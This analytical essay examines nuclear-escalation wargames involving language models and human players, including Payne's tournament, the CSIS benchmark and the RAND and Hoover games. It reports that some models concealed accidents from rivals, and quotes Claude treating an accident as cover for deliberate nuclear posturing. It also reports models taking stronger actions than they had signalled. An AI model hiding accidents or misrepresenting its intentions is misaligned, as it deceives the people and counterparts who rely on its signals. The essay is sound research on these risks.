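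The forecasts are better evidence of misreading. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' aggression by 43 points on average, and by 200 points or more in 11% of its forecasts. Gemini tended to overestimate aggression, but it also made one of the worst underestimates. On turn 19 of a game with a 20-turn limit, it noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes. Gemini had described GPT-5.2's past behaviour correctly, but GPT-5.2 was now losing and had only one more turn after this one.

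### Accidents taken for intent

At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games, or 86%. That figure mostly reflects the rule Payne set. If each nuclear-level move has a 10% chance of an accident, a game with 20 such moves has an 88% chance of at least one.

The models' responses to these accidents are more informative. The simulation told the affected side about its accident and prompted it to consider telling its rival, but none ever disclosed an accident. Some looked for an advantage instead. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

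The rivals generally treated accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human bias of explaining other people's behaviour by their character when circumstances are to blame.

But assuming intent was often reasonable. Claude exceeded its signals in 70% of its middle-level moves, and the chance of an accident was never above 15%. Accidents can therefore explain at most about a fifth of these cases, and a rival that assumed they were deliberate would usually have been right. The same assumption was much riskier against GPT-5.2, which went well beyond its signals in only about 10% of all its moves, so accidents could account for a large share of those cases. A good test would check whether a system's estimate of how likely an escalation is to be accidental fits the opponent it is facing.

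The rules also gave the models little reason to admit an accident. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, so an accident usually helped the side that had it. An admission would also have proved little, because a side that had escalated on purpose could have said the same thing.

### What the 95% figure means

The study became known for the figure of 95%, which is easy to misuse because Payne reports it for two different things. Both sides sent nuclear signals in 95% of the games, and at least one side reached tactical nuclear use in 95% of them. Each figure corresponds to 20 of the 21 games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the first figure in its headline and quotes Payne giving the second.

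People who wrote that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games were repeating what Payne had said, but the figure probably overstates actual use. Payne's category covers every action scoring 450 or more, including two threats of a strategic strike, which score 850 and 950. Three times, a side seems to have made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

Reading 95% as the share of decisions, or as the chance of all-out war, would be a worse mistake. Judging by the model-by-model counts, both sides reached the tactical level in 12 games and only one side did in eight. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model chose actions at or above that level in at most 11% of its moves.

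All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which its instructions said that whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule escalated its choices, which were a final warning in one game and the tactical strikes in the other. Both games ended at once, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain. Payne (2026) acknowledges in his short summary, *Shall we play a game?*, that two of the three cases were accidents. The critique on LessWrong objects that accidents could only make an action more forceful, and that Payne then included the results in the models' totals.

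### Whether either side stepped back

Nuclear threats rarely made the other side retreat. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. They did so less often after actions at the level of tactical use or higher, though Payne gives that rate as 18% in one place and 14% (four of 28 cases) in another.

These percentages need to be compared with how often opponents stepped down after ordinary moves. If that rate was also 25%, nuclear threats made no difference. If it was only 5%, the threats worked fairly well, even though they failed most of the time.

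The models chose none of the eight options for conceding something, not even symbolic gestures of restraint. The mildest action they took was to return all their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of moves. Most people would call that stepping back, so Payne's statement that no model ever chose withdrawal is slightly overstated.

### GPT-5.2 and the deadlines

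Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, play stopped after 12 to 20 turns and the side holding more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight. The average score of its actions rose from 78 to 200, while the averages for Claude and Gemini hardly changed.

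Chance alone is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline. If its six wins had been spread at random across its 12 games against other models, that would have happened only about 3% of the time.

The deadline may not have been the cause, however, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the models were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that their government would be overthrown and that "all options must be considered". The scenarios in the games without deadlines were less extreme. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

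He also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when the simulation did not enforce the deadline. Those rounds would be better evidence that the deadline mattered, but they do not seem to be among the 21 games. The scenario about competing for mineral deposits also suggests that the deadline mattered, since it had one but no threat to national survival. In its final turn against Claude, GPT-5.2's stated reasoning was that it was behind and had no later turn to recover, and it then used a nuclear weapon and won.

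A safety test run only in calm conditions with no deadline would have given a misleading picture of GPT-5.2. Real crises often have deadlines, set for example by an ultimatum or a missile's flight time.

### The first studies, in 2024

In an early study of language models in wargames, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 kinds of action. All five models showed some escalation, which was hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback escalated the most. Because each simulation used only one model, the study did not test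 how different systems would respond to each other.

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in a simulated US-China crisis that had no nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were considerably more aggressive than the national security experts, and the scenario's wording heavily influenced them. They also failed to adjust to differences between opponents. No one uses models this old for serious work any more, so the results are mainly useful as history.

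### Reducing escalation with simple changes

Elbaum and Panter (2025) argued in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that simple precautions could remove much of this danger. They reused the simulation from Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They expected it to escalate readily, which would make it a hard test of their methods. They ran the simulation ten times for each change and compared the average escalation score per country.

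| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it makes the model keep to its most likely answers, which here were evidently milder than the rest. The same change could make matters worse in a model whose most likely answer is to attack. A short summary of research on escalation had much less effect, a reduction of 8%.

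The unmodified model took about six nuclear actions across all ten runs, and the instruction to consider de-escalation reduced that to zero. Tension still rose over the 14 days whichever change Elbaum and Panter made.

Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation depends heavily on settings that any user can change. But in each run they changed the settings for all eight countries at once, and a military can change only its own software. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 mostly held back and its opponents took advantage, which suggests what might happen to a side that shows restraint alone. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their goals. A useful follow-up would give the de-escalation instruction to only one side and test whether the other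 side also de-escalates or exploits the restraint.

### Whether the games create the escalation they find

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that acted more forcefully, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that gained enough territory won outright. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its rival conceded at least as much in the same turn, and the rules did not reward a settlement that left both countries intact. An all-out nuclear attack counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one in the same turn. A model that worked out these rules and played to win would escalate, whatever it might recommend to a real government.

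This explains a good deal but not everything, since GPT-5.2 faced the same scoring in the open-ended games and usually held back. A military could also choose a bad measure of success for its own software, as the US Navy may have done by rewarding speed from data to effect. It is therefore useful to know how models behave under a bad rule, as long as nobody assumes they behave that way in general.

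Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' failure to de-escalate to the text they are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie did not test it.

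They also argue that games between language models are not really wargames, because the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgment. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do. It matters much less for predicting how two machines would behave, since that requires data about machines.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers a different explanation. AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, the countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on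 its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

That comparison suggests that a model's goal can matter more than its weapons. The evidence is thin, since League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also say they cannot tell why their first two versions turned out so differently from Payne's games, because they had changed both the goals and the way players chose their moves.

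More realistic scenarios may also lead to less extreme results. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulated runs of conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Sides that used nuclear weapons first usually did so because they were about to lose the regional conventional war, and their strikes were usually limited. Most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay says exercises with human players support these findings, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he had given the model material from wargames and required it to weigh escalation against restraint.

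### Newer models

Newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested. The later studies differ too much from his to count as replications, but they suggest which of his results may still hold.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the largest of these studies. It tested eight American and Chinese models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 151 scenarios. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of their answers.

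GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and the gap between its benchmark results and its record in Payne's games looks very large. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark counted answers and Payne counted games. The two sides in Payne's tournament made an average of about 31 moves per game between them. If each move had a 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in a little under half the games. The rest of the gap could come from the scoring, the scenarios or the presence of a rival that retaliates. The benchmark asked single questions, so it cannot show how a rival's replies would affect a model's restraint.

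The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer to an escalation question in all five runs only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 this figure was 42%. A commander who asked such a model once would not learn what it tends to recommend. Gemini answered escalation questions most consistently, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

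The models also answered differently depending on which country they were advising, choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most eight percentage points.

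An informal test from November 2026 suggests that one model's results may not hold for another, even from the same company. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 of their own civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. This was one blogger's experiment with a single decision, but it is easy to repeat, and a military that intends to use such a model against a named country should repeat it.

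### How to design a paired test

A good design would keep Payne's separate record of forecasts, signals and actions, and change one thing at a time.

Testers should let each side read the other's signal before it chooses an action. They can then compare what the sender intended, how the receiver interpreted the signal and what the receiver did. Some signals should be honest warnings and others bluffs, because it is equally dangerous for a system to treat every signal as honest or every signal as a bluff.

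Testers should also vary the opponents. A copy of the system being tested is the easiest opponent to arrange, but it may share that system's blind spots. Systems from other developers would help, as would simple programs that always copy the other side's last move, always back down or act at random. Each system should play both sides of every scenario, with real country names in some runs and invented ones in others.

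To measure the effect of an accident, testers can save a game and continue it several times from that point, with and without the accident. They can add a version in which the side that had the accident says so, and another in which a side that escalated deliberately claims it was an accident. Some simulated accidents should weaken an action, such as an order that never arrives, because real malfunctions can weaken actions as well as strengthen them. The systems should be told that accidents are possible and roughly how common they are.

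Testers should study deadlines the same way, using identical scenarios and changing only the sentence that sets the time limit. They should also vary the scoring, so that in some games both sides do well if they settle. A system that escalates only when the rules reward it needs better goals, but if it escalates under every rule, the military should not use it for this purpose.

Jensen and colleagues recommend randomising the order of the options and checking whether the list leaves out something a model would choose instead. When they added "none of the above", models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, often to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

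These tests need many runs. All-out war occurred in three of Payne's 21 games (14%), but if the games were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 36%. Testers need almost 400 games under the same conditions to estimate a rate near 50% to within five percentage points. Even a modest test of eight systems has 64 pairings if each system plays both sides against every system, including itself. Testing each pairing in seven scenarios, with and without deadlines and with and without accidents, takes 53,760 games at 30 runs per combination. If the games were as long as Payne's, the models would write about two billion words of reasoning. A military could afford that, but its analysts could read only a tiny sample and would have to rely on software to find the games that went wrong.

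### The missing opponent

The biggest problem is that the testers do not have the rival's real system, and more runs do not solve it. Military decision software is secret, and the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes this secrecy as a challenge for studying how such software might affect a nuclear crisis. The rival will also update its software, and its officers may overrule the software's decisions.

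The benchmark results suggest that a public model from the rival's country is a poor substitute. Among the Chinese models, ERNIE chose nuclear options in 8% of its answers about escalation and GLM in 23%, the lowest and highest rates of all eight models. An American tester would get very different answers depending on which of the two represented China. Jensen and colleagues add that a model can behave differently once an organisation adds its own instructions, documents and tools.

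Another approach is to have one's own model play the rival. This is easy, but it may only show what American software, trained largely on public text, would do in China's place. GPT-5.2 made this kind of error in Payne's games when it attributed Claude's habit of taking stronger action than it had signaled to poor self-control.

A military can also search for the kinds of rival that would be dangerous without knowing which kind it faces. It measures how strongly its own system responds and calculates how strongly a rival would have to respond for the exchange to escalate. For example, if the system responds with half the force it detects, a rival would have to respond with more than twice the force it receives. This limit applies whatever software the rival uses. But the calculation assumes that the system measures the rival's force correctly and responds in the same proportion every time,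 and the language models tested in 2026 often gave different answers when a test was repeated.

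## Wargames in which people command automated forces

Games between language models leave out the people who decide how much to delegate to a machine, and the people on the other side who must work out what it is doing. Researchers study both groups with wargames. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, says a wargame has four ingredients: human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario.

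Such a game can record which autonomy setting a commander chooses, what the commander wants the opponent to conclude from it, and what the opponent actually concludes. Players can also explain their decisions afterwards. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, calls this debrief essential, because a game played once or twice is useful largely for learning how and why people made their decisions. The weakness is that the machines are usually imaginary. Whoever runs the game decides what they can do and when they fail, so the results are evidence about how people treat machines, not about real software.

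### RAND's game, move by move

RAND's 2020 study of deterrence and thinking machines included a game set in a future East Asia. China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and everyone had autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation lists the moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The carrier depended so little on modern systems that this hardly mattered.
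2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China simply watched.
3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans were bewildered and saw no point in it, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and drones launched from ships to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk.
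5. Japan and the United States sent out submarine hunters, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew on board, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the allied fleet around the Senkakus. Missile defences responded, but the fleet suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory.

When the game ended, the American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

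According to RAND, players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. The second move suggests why signaling this way is difficult. An opponent can't see a software setting from outside the ship, so it has to take the sender's word for it. Even if it believes the sender, it learns only that the ships will shoot down incoming missiles, which doesn't threaten an opponent who wants to watch. The setting might have mattered a great deal, though, if a Chinese aircraft had strayed too close.

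The blockade is the game's clearest case of people failing to interpret a machine. People often make sense of an odd move by asking what they would have wanted in the other commander's place, which doesn't work if no commander chose the move. But Laoshi was fictional, so a person presumably made up its order or the rule behind it, and the American players misunderstood that person's idea of how a machine would behave.

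RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The moves in the game are at least as strong evidence that China misjudged what the allies would tolerate. China may have thought its attacks carried little risk because nobody was on board the cargo ship or the aircraft. The allies accepted the blockade and the sinking of the ship, but decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable after they lost the aircraft. Yuna Huh Wong, who led the study, recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had speculated about a war in which only robots destroyed each other and nobody cared. She says that after the first deaths it was "a different game".

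### Why the cautious side lost the initiative

RAND concluded from this that escalation is less likely, and a miscalculation does less harm, when people make most of the decisions and machines make up most of the force. People have a chance to stop a mistake, and a lost machine gives a government less reason to retaliate. RAND judged the reverse arrangement, in which machines decide and people are exposed to attack, to be the most dangerous. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement. China had delegated many decisions to AI but still had crews on its older vessels, including the submarine.

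The safer arrangement had a drawback, because the allies spent most of the game reacting while China chose when to escalate. A side that knows its opponent's procedures require a pause can act during that pause, leaving the opponent to accept the result or escalate.

This objection to caution is serious, but the game is weak evidence for it. China's victory depended on when play stopped, and it might have lost a carrier if the game had continued for one more move. RAND also didn't run a second version in which the allies delegated more, so nobody knows whether they would have done better or just reached the missile exchange sooner.

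### Whether it matters that nobody is on board

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tests one half of RAND's comparison, the part about who is physically present. In its games, American national security practitioners had to respond after an opponent shot down a US military aircraft. Lin-Greenberg repeated the game several times, randomly varying only whether the aircraft had a crew. Every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed retaliatory strikes, and no team that lost a drone did, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*.

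Two real incidents fit this result. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

This result can be reconciled with RAND's game, where the loss of uncrewed aircraft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine. RAND's allies had also endured a blockade and lost a ship, while Lin-Greenberg's players were responding to one shootdown. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations, but that these tend to be less intense. RAND's game suggests how several of these small confrontations could add up to a large one.

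Players also thought that crewed and uncrewed aircraft would send different signals. Offered a B-2 bomber or an uncrewed equivalent, some chose the B-2 because it put American lives at stake, as the garrison in West Berlin had. Many teams asked to send both, the crewed bomber to signal resolve and the uncrewed one to signal capability, according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). RAND similarly concluded that crewed systems may deter better, but added that allies may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment.

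People lower down the chain of command may treat uncrewed vehicles as expendable. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a ground battle between American and Russian companies, played once as a baseline and once with AI-enabled systems. Players used robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often openly as bait. That may be sensible in a war, but in a crisis, an opponent who sees an armed vehicle advancing cannot know that its owner expects to lose it.

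### The CSIS crisis games

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, published in 2024, reports two tabletop exercises from early 2023. The 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience, advised a nuclear-armed country called Green. Its nuclear-armed rival, Purple, was in a dispute with Green's ally Orange. The organisers scripted Purple to escalate whatever the players did. The three rounds went from a crisis to a limited missile strike that killed four of Green's advisers, and then to widespread attacks on Green and Orange, along with a nuclear threat.

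The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its national security system, and the other knew only that the system included some AI. Everything else was the same for both groups.

In the second and third rounds, players rated the risk that their chosen response would lead to nuclear escalation, on a scale from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large nuclear attack on civilians). Neither these ratings nor the overall forcefulness of players' first responses differed significantly between the two groups. Over 60% of the players in each group combined different tools, such as diplomacy and sanctions.

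However, players who knew about Purple's AI probed and fought differently from those who did not. In the first round, the informed group chose the mildest kind of signal ten times, compared with four times in the uninformed group, because they expected Purple's software to notice weak signals. The uninformed group preferred medium-strength signals that would test Purple's reaction. In the third round, the uninformed group struck back significantly harder, and some of its members argued for "escalating to de-escalate".

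Both groups of players also wanted more surveillance aircraft in the region. They recognised that Purple's automated warning system might interpret the flights as preparation for an attack, but decided to send the aircraft anyway. CSIS considers that error unlikely because the software's training data would include many surveillance flights and few wars. This reasoning is sound only if Purple's designers base the alarm threshold on that data, rather than setting it low for fear of missing an attack.

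Some players also worried that an attack that cut Purple's communications would leave its models working from old information and giving worse advice. So an attack meant to weaken an opponent's AI could make the opponent less predictable.

CSIS concludes that the balance of AI capabilities does not affect perceived escalation risk, but the study's design does not support so broad a conclusion. The two groups differed in what they knew about Purple's AI. Neither group faced a rival without AI or one with much better AI than Green's. CSIS lists such comparisons as future work.

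The sample was also small. If a fifth of one group of about 15 people made some aggressive choice, around 70% of the other group would have to make it for a standard test to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The players also talked within their groups before choosing, so their answers were not fully independent. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect of AI on perceived risk.

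### The Hoover Institution's Taiwan games

Schneider's team at Hoover has run a game about an AI-enabled weapon from both sides of a crisis over Taiwan. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports the American side and compares the human players with language models. The 214 players, in 48 teams, acted as senior officials advising the president. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and its commander wanted to switch on a new system that linked all the ships' defences. The system could fire by itself or wait for a person's approval, and was 25% to 30% more effective when it fired by itself.

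Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied what they told each team about the system's accuracy in assessing threats during tests (70–85% or 95–99%) and its crew's training (basic or thorough). Each team then recommended rules for using the system. In the second move, the system opened fire on the militia boats and killed many of the people on board, whatever the team had recommended. China then either pressed for control of Taiwan's air and sea or called for calm.

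Only China's behaviour had a statistically significant effect on what the human teams did. It is surprising that the system's accuracy did not, because the script describes hundreds of incidents over three days. In 300 incidents, a system that is right 95% of the time would make 15 errors, and one that is right 70% of the time would make 90. The teams may not have thought about the numbers this way, or the study may have missed an effect. With about 24 teams at each accuracy level, it could reliably detect only a large effect, such as an increase from 30% to 70% in the share of teams choosing an option.

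Teams that chose de-escalatory options in the first move still chose aggressive ones 65% of the time in the second, compared with 94% for teams that chose aggressive options first. Both figures are probably too high, because the scoring counts collecting intelligence and preserving the status quo as aggressive.

In the autumn of 2025 the journalist Joshua Keating took part in a version in Washington in which congressional-style staffers and China specialists played Chinese leaders. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes how his group advised Xi Jinping on whether to activate a similar system, which had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. They approved it on condition that a person gave the final order to fire. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing some of the Americans on board. American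 politicians demanded retaliation, US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that President Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan.

All the groups kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. This is modest evidence that such people are reluctant to give up the final decision, at least in a wargame. The malfunction was scripted, so it is not evidence that human approval fails to prevent accidents. The players may have overlooked that the 95% figure measured only how well the system assessed threats. No accuracy score would have shown that the system could fire without the required order.

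### Games about vulnerable nuclear command

The largest of these experiments concerned cyberattacks, and the players brought up automation themselves. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game with 580 players, about 29% of them not American, in 115 teams. It was run at the US Naval War College and other venues, including some in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region. In a second scenario, which most teams also played, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Teams had no live opponent, and their choices in the first scenario did not affect the second.

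The researchers varied whether a team had a cyberattack that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, and whether the team learned that the neighbour had such an attack against it. Some teams faced one of these conditions, some both and some neither. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario.

| What the team's country had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
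|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack only | 41% | 21% |
| A cyberattack and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Many strategists had expected the opposite, that a country afraid of losing control of its weapons would use them while it still could. In the weakness-only group, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their weapons would work. Players' confidence in cyberattacks was more dangerous than their fear of the weakness. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only a cyberattack used it, often as part of a wider plan to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. Players were so confident in this kind of attack that over 30% of the teams without one included it in their plans anyway.

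The result on nuclear use is fairly strong. In the second scenario, 9% of all teams, probably nine or ten, used nuclear weapons, and every one of them had a cyberattack available. If having a cyberattack made no difference, the chance of that happening would be well under 1%. The difference in alerts in the first scenario is less convincing, since luck alone would produce a gap that size about one time in five.

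The weakness also led many teams to give lower-level commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch. They did this to make sure they could still retaliate, and in the hope of deterring the neighbour. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on its command network, and planned to tell the neighbour so.

If that team had faced an identical opponent, both sides would have had a cyberattack and a weakness. Roughly a fifth of teams with both used their cyberattack in the first scenario, when this team gave its order, and 92% did in the second. This team had made that same attack a trigger for nuclear retaliation, while some players expected such attacks to be covert and less likely to escalate. No such exchange happened in the games because each team played alone, but a paired version would be well worth running.

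### Where the games disagree

The designs differ enough to explain some of the disagreement.

| Game | Players | What the organisers varied | What they scripted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Number not given in RAND's summary; one game | Nothing | The opening situation |
| CSIS | 29, in two exercises | Knowledge of the rival's AI | All the rival's moves |
| Hoover, American side | 214, in 48 teams | AI accuracy, crew training, China's behaviour | The misfire |
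| Hoover, Chinese side | Staffers and China specialists, in several groups | Not reported | The malfunction and the American reaction |
| Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer | 580, in 115 teams | Cyberattack and weakness | All the rival's moves |

The games' results conflict on whether uncertainty makes people more careful. In the CSIS games, players who knew little about Purple's AI attacked harder once the fighting had spread. In the nuclear command games, players who were unsure of their own weapons held back. Perhaps people want to test an opponent's strength when they doubt it, but avoid a test when the doubt is about their own. Nobody has varied both kinds of doubt in the same game.

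Players also disagreed about when to remove people from the loop. Washington staffers playing China refused to do so for a new weapon, while RAND's players did it to show resolve. Some teams in the nuclear games automated retaliation because they feared that an enemy would cut off the person who gives the order, which makes human approval look like a weakness. A general survey of whether officers want to keep control may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do under that fear.

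A smaller game, adapted from Stanford's, supports RAND's warning about caution. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an American security council led by people with one that followed an AI's recommendations. The people kept escalating to show they would confront China, while the AI played defensively, and the team playing China pressed harder against the defensive side. Lamparth and colleagues, by contrast, found that language models could be more aggressive than people. The Americans playing China may also have pressed as they imagined China would, a problem known as mirror-imaging. The same doubt applies to the Washington staffers in Hoover's game.

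### Why one game cannot give a probability

RAND played its game once, and it ended in a missile exchange. Even if that game were a random draw from all the ways the scenario could go, the result would be compatible with a true rate of missile exchanges anywhere between about 3% and 100%. Different players might have ignored the blockade or talked after losing the first aircraft.

Running a wargame more times narrows the statistical uncertainty in its results, but applying those results to real crises is a bigger problem. If about 100 teams played the second scenario in the nuclear command games, the 9% rate of nuclear use has an uncertainty range of roughly 4% to 16%. The rate estimates how often people like these players choose nuclear weapons in this game, after an invasion and with the researchers' mix of cyberattacks and weaknesses. Estimating the chance of nuclear war would require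 multiplying that rate by the chance that such a crisis happens, which no wargame measures, and assuming that real leaders behave like players who know that nobody will die.

In Hoover's American-side game, the researchers scripted the AI system to misfire in every run to see how people would respond. Scripted events like this can't be used as forecasts.

Reusing games built for other purposes is also risky. Heath (2023) warns in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* that games simulating combat are a poor basis for conclusions about deterrence or escalation, because political questions require different information from military ones. A game can model missile ranges in detail but provide little basis for judging what would make a government back down.

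A single game is better at revealing possibilities that planners had missed, such as RAND's one-ship blockade. Wong cites Thomas Schelling's remark that people, however intelligent, cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. Researchers can then repeat a surprise like the blockade with many teams, telling half that a commander ordered it and half that a machine did.

Wargames can also use a real machine instead of an imaginary one. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic game in which people played NATO and an AI played Russia, producing a single national decision instead of separate military actions. The game mainly tested whether the AI was a realistic opponent. The same set-up could test whether people correctly interpret what a machine does, and whether they do better once they know what they are facing.

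## Deciding what a machine may do without a person's approval

The wargame players disagreed about when to take people out of the loop. Militaries face the same choice with real systems, one function at a time, and a simple inequality shows what it depends on. Suppose an alarm is right with probability a. Let L be the extra harm a military suffers in a real attack if it waits for a person to confirm the alarm, and H the harm it causes by responding to a false one. An automatic response does better than waiting when

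a × L > (1 − a) × H

An alarm that is right 9% of the time, like the one in the earlier example, justifies an automatic response only if L is more than about ten times H. The inequality overstates the case for human approval because it assumes that a person with time to check always gets the answer right, which the crew of the *Vincennes* did not.

Opponents of delegation mostly argue that H is larger than militaries think, and supporters argue the same about L. A separate argument is that automation can prevent the attack altogether, because an adversary will believe a threat that nobody can call off.

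### Fighting that outruns leaders

Scharre calls the main danger a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Rival automated weapons could exchange fire just as quickly, before any leader knew that fighting had begun.

In a 2017 article, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer described how two swarms of autonomous weapons might start a war by mistake. The swarms watch each other at close range, and whichever fires first may destroy the other. Because waiting is dangerous for both sides, a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket's flame could lead them to fire. Sunlight also caused a Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983, but Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had several minutes to question the warning.

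A military may not know when its own weapons would shoot first. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) gives two possible reasons, a glitch or a learned strategy that includes striking early and that no commander foresaw. Learned strategies can look strange even to experts, who described the games that the Go program AlphaGo played against itself as "from an alternate dimension". An onboard recorder could help explain a shot afterwards, but by then the other side may already have retaliated.

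Leys doubts that engineers can solve this by making weapons predictable, since a more adaptable enemy would exploit their predictability. That is a problem for Sacks's tripwire, which depends on predictable weapons. Experience may not help much either, because militaries keep replacing their systems, and what they learn from an encounter between two old systems may not apply to the next pair.

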